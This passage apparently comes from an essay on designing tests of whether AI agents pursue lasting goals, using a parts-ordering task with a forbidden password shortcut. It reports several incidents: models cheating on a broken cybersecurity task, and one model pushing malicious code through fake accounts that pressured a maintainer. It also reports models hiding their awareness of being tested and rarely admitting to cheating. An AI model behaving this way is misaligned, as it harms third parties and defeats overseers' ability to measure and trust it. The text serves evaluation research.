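| **Website fails** | A flexible agent finds the form | An agent with a goal of its own may look for another route |

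The lower right cell is the most useful one, because it separates a habit from a goal of the agent's own.

The agent has to know about the cancellation. In the stock-trading experiment where researchers quietly edited the original prompt, some agents may have kept pursuing profit because they missed the change. To check this, the tester can stop a copy of the agent just after the message and ask it whether the shop still wants the part. The website also has to accept canceled orders without showing an error message, which would give the agent another reason to stop.

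To test whether the agent's aim depends on its training, the tester can train two copies of an open model on shop orders, with cancellations in 10 percent of the orders for one copy and in none for the other. If both copies learn to switch routes equally well but only the copy trained without cancellations pursues canceled orders, the difference in training changed the aim without affecting the flexibility.

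### Offer a permitted route and a forbidden shortcut

When the website fails, the agent can place the order by emailing a form or by using the owner's password, which it can find in a shared folder. Its instructions forbid using other people's passwords, but the form takes longer, which gives the agent a reason to break the rule. The tester records which method the agent uses.

The permitted route must work. The UK's AI Security Institute once misconfigured a cybersecurity task, which made it impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation system. That is alarming, but it doesn't show how often the model would have cheated if it could have succeeded honestly.

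Some runs should allow the agent to use the password. If it never does so in those runs, it may not know how, and its good behavior in the other runs is weak evidence of its propensities. The record of what the agent did should come from the computer's logs rather than the agent's own account, because models rarely admit to cheating, according to The Decoder.

Nothing in the test should reach real people. AISI gave models internet access in its July 2026 evaluation, as was its normal practice at the time. AISI (2026) reports that, in the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The institute says this caused no real-world harm.

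### Repeat the test and write down the predictions

A test in a single shop is a narrow basis for a claim about flexibility. Even one grackle's speed varies a lot from one reversal to the next. Wu and colleagues found that the same model could match people almost perfectly on one experiment and hardly at all on another, sometimes when both experiments came from the same paper. The tester might therefore build 20 versions of the problem in different jobs, such as booking hotel rooms or sending samples to a laboratory.

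Before the test, people who hold each view should write down what they expect and what would change their minds. Otherwise, if the agent stops when the manager cancels the order, someone who believes it has a lasting goal could say afterward that the goal was to please the manager. That might be true, but checking it would require another test, perhaps one in which pleasing the manager and following the instructions call for different actions.

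### When the system recognizes the test

An agent may leave the owner's password alone because it suspects it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases, though it may not have acted on that possibility each time. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites a narrower figure from Anthropic's own audit. Signs inside the model linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behavior.

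The effect on a measure of propensity could be large. If *q* is the share of runs in which the model suspects a test, the overall rate of violations is

rate = q × v(suspects) + (1 − q) × v(doesn't suspect)

where each *v* is the violation rate in that kind of run. Suppose a model breaks the rule in 1 percent of the runs where it suspects a test and 20 percent of the others. If it suspects a test 96 percent of the time, the tester will see violations in about 1.8 percent of runs. If it suspects one only 10 percent of the time in ordinary work, the rate there will be about 18 percent. The test would then be wrong by a factor of ten. If the model were just as suspicious at work, or behaved the same either way, the test would be accurate.

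Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they think they are being tested. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of being tested, and less when researchers added it. Testers can't solve this by discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test, because a model may recognize a test without saying so. In tests that IAPS cites, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions.

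This uncertainty already affects how people read real results. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of better training or because they were aware of the evaluation.

Bad behavior is still informative when a model thinks the situation is simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reconstructed the July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were not real, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat such actions as important evidence of misalignment. Good behavior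 is weaker evidence, because a model that would misbehave elsewhere could also behave well in the test.

Testers can reduce the problem by copying real work closely, including its boring parts and irrelevant files. They can also deliberately vary the model's awareness of being tested, as Hobbhahn describes, which gives separate estimates of the two violation rates. Telling the model that it is not in a test is unlikely to work, since its training data may include testers saying that.

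### What 100 clean runs show

Suppose the tester gives an agent all 20 jobs, under each of the four combinations of a working or failing route and a standing or canceled order. Five runs of each make 400 runs in total, 100 for each combination. The results might look like this:

| | The order stands | The manager cancels the order |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual route works** | Completes 90 orders | Completes 3 orders |
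| **Usual route fails** | Completes 76 by the permitted route and never uses the shortcut | Never looks for another route |

The agent is fairly flexible and almost always abandons the goal when the manager does. The drop from 90 to 76 has a 95 percent interval of roughly 4 to 24 points, so switching probably lowers its performance, but it is uncertain by how much.

It is tempting to conclude from the lower left cell that the agent doesn't break rules. But an agent with a small violation rate *p* can easily get through 100 runs without a violation. The chance of that is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, and the upper 95 percent bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent:

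(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

The agent could therefore break the rule in up to about 3 percent of such situations. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer, and this shortcut works for any large test with no violations. A company whose agents encountered 10,000 failed orders a year could see 300 violations without contradicting the result. Lowering the bound to 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 clean runs.

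The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, and five runs of the same job are not. If runs of the same job have a correlation of 0.5, the 100 runs are worth only about

100 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 33

independent ones, which raises the bound to about 9 percent. It would be better to build 100 different jobs and run each of them once.

Test recognition can weaken the evidence far more. In the worst case, the agent suspects a test in 96 of the 100 runs and always behaves well when it does. Only the other four runs then provide evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. If those four contain no violations, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its violation rate in such runs is 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or about 53 percent. The tester would need about 2,500 runs to get 100 in which the agent suspected nothing.

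Small counts are also a poor basis for ranking systems. If a second agent used the shortcut in 3 of its 100 runs, that would be weak evidence of a difference, because with two equally likely rule-breakers, all three violations would still come from the same agent about a quarter of the time. Larger counts are more useful, even from fewer runs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of AISI's 43 runs, or 21 percent. The 95 percent interval is about 11 to 35 percent, so the behavior was clearly not a fluke in that evaluation. But those runs came from one kind of cybersecurity challenge with the usual safeguards off, and the interval doesn't apply to the model's behavior in a repair shop.

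### Which view each result would support

The invented results above fit the view that flexibility shows only competence. Kokotajlo could still say that the agent wanted the part until the manager canceled it, so the results would count against a lasting goal but not against his broader use of the word. An agent that was hiding a lasting goal from its testers would also produce them. Other results would point elsewhere:

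| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| The agent switches routes well and stops when the manager cancels, even when it has no sign of a test | Flexibility shows competence, and the user supplies the aim |
| The agent keeps finding new routes to canceled orders, across many jobs and kinds of training | Flexible pursuit comes with a lasting goal, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect |
| Both trained copies switch equally well, but only the one that never saw a cancellation pursues canceled orders | Danger depends on which aim generalizes |
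| The agent completes canceled orders on the website but doesn't look for another route when it fails | The agent has a habit |
| The agent gets stuck or makes harmful mistakes when the usual route fails | Failure to cope is the main hazard |
| The agent switches well in some jobs and badly in others, and its component abilities don't explain why | Flexibility is not a single trait |
| Across many systems, better switchers use the forbidden shortcut more often, though all of them know how to use it | Flexibility is a warning sign of harmful conduct |
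| The agent never uses the shortcut but suspects a test in nearly every run | No view, until testers know how suspicion changes its behavior |
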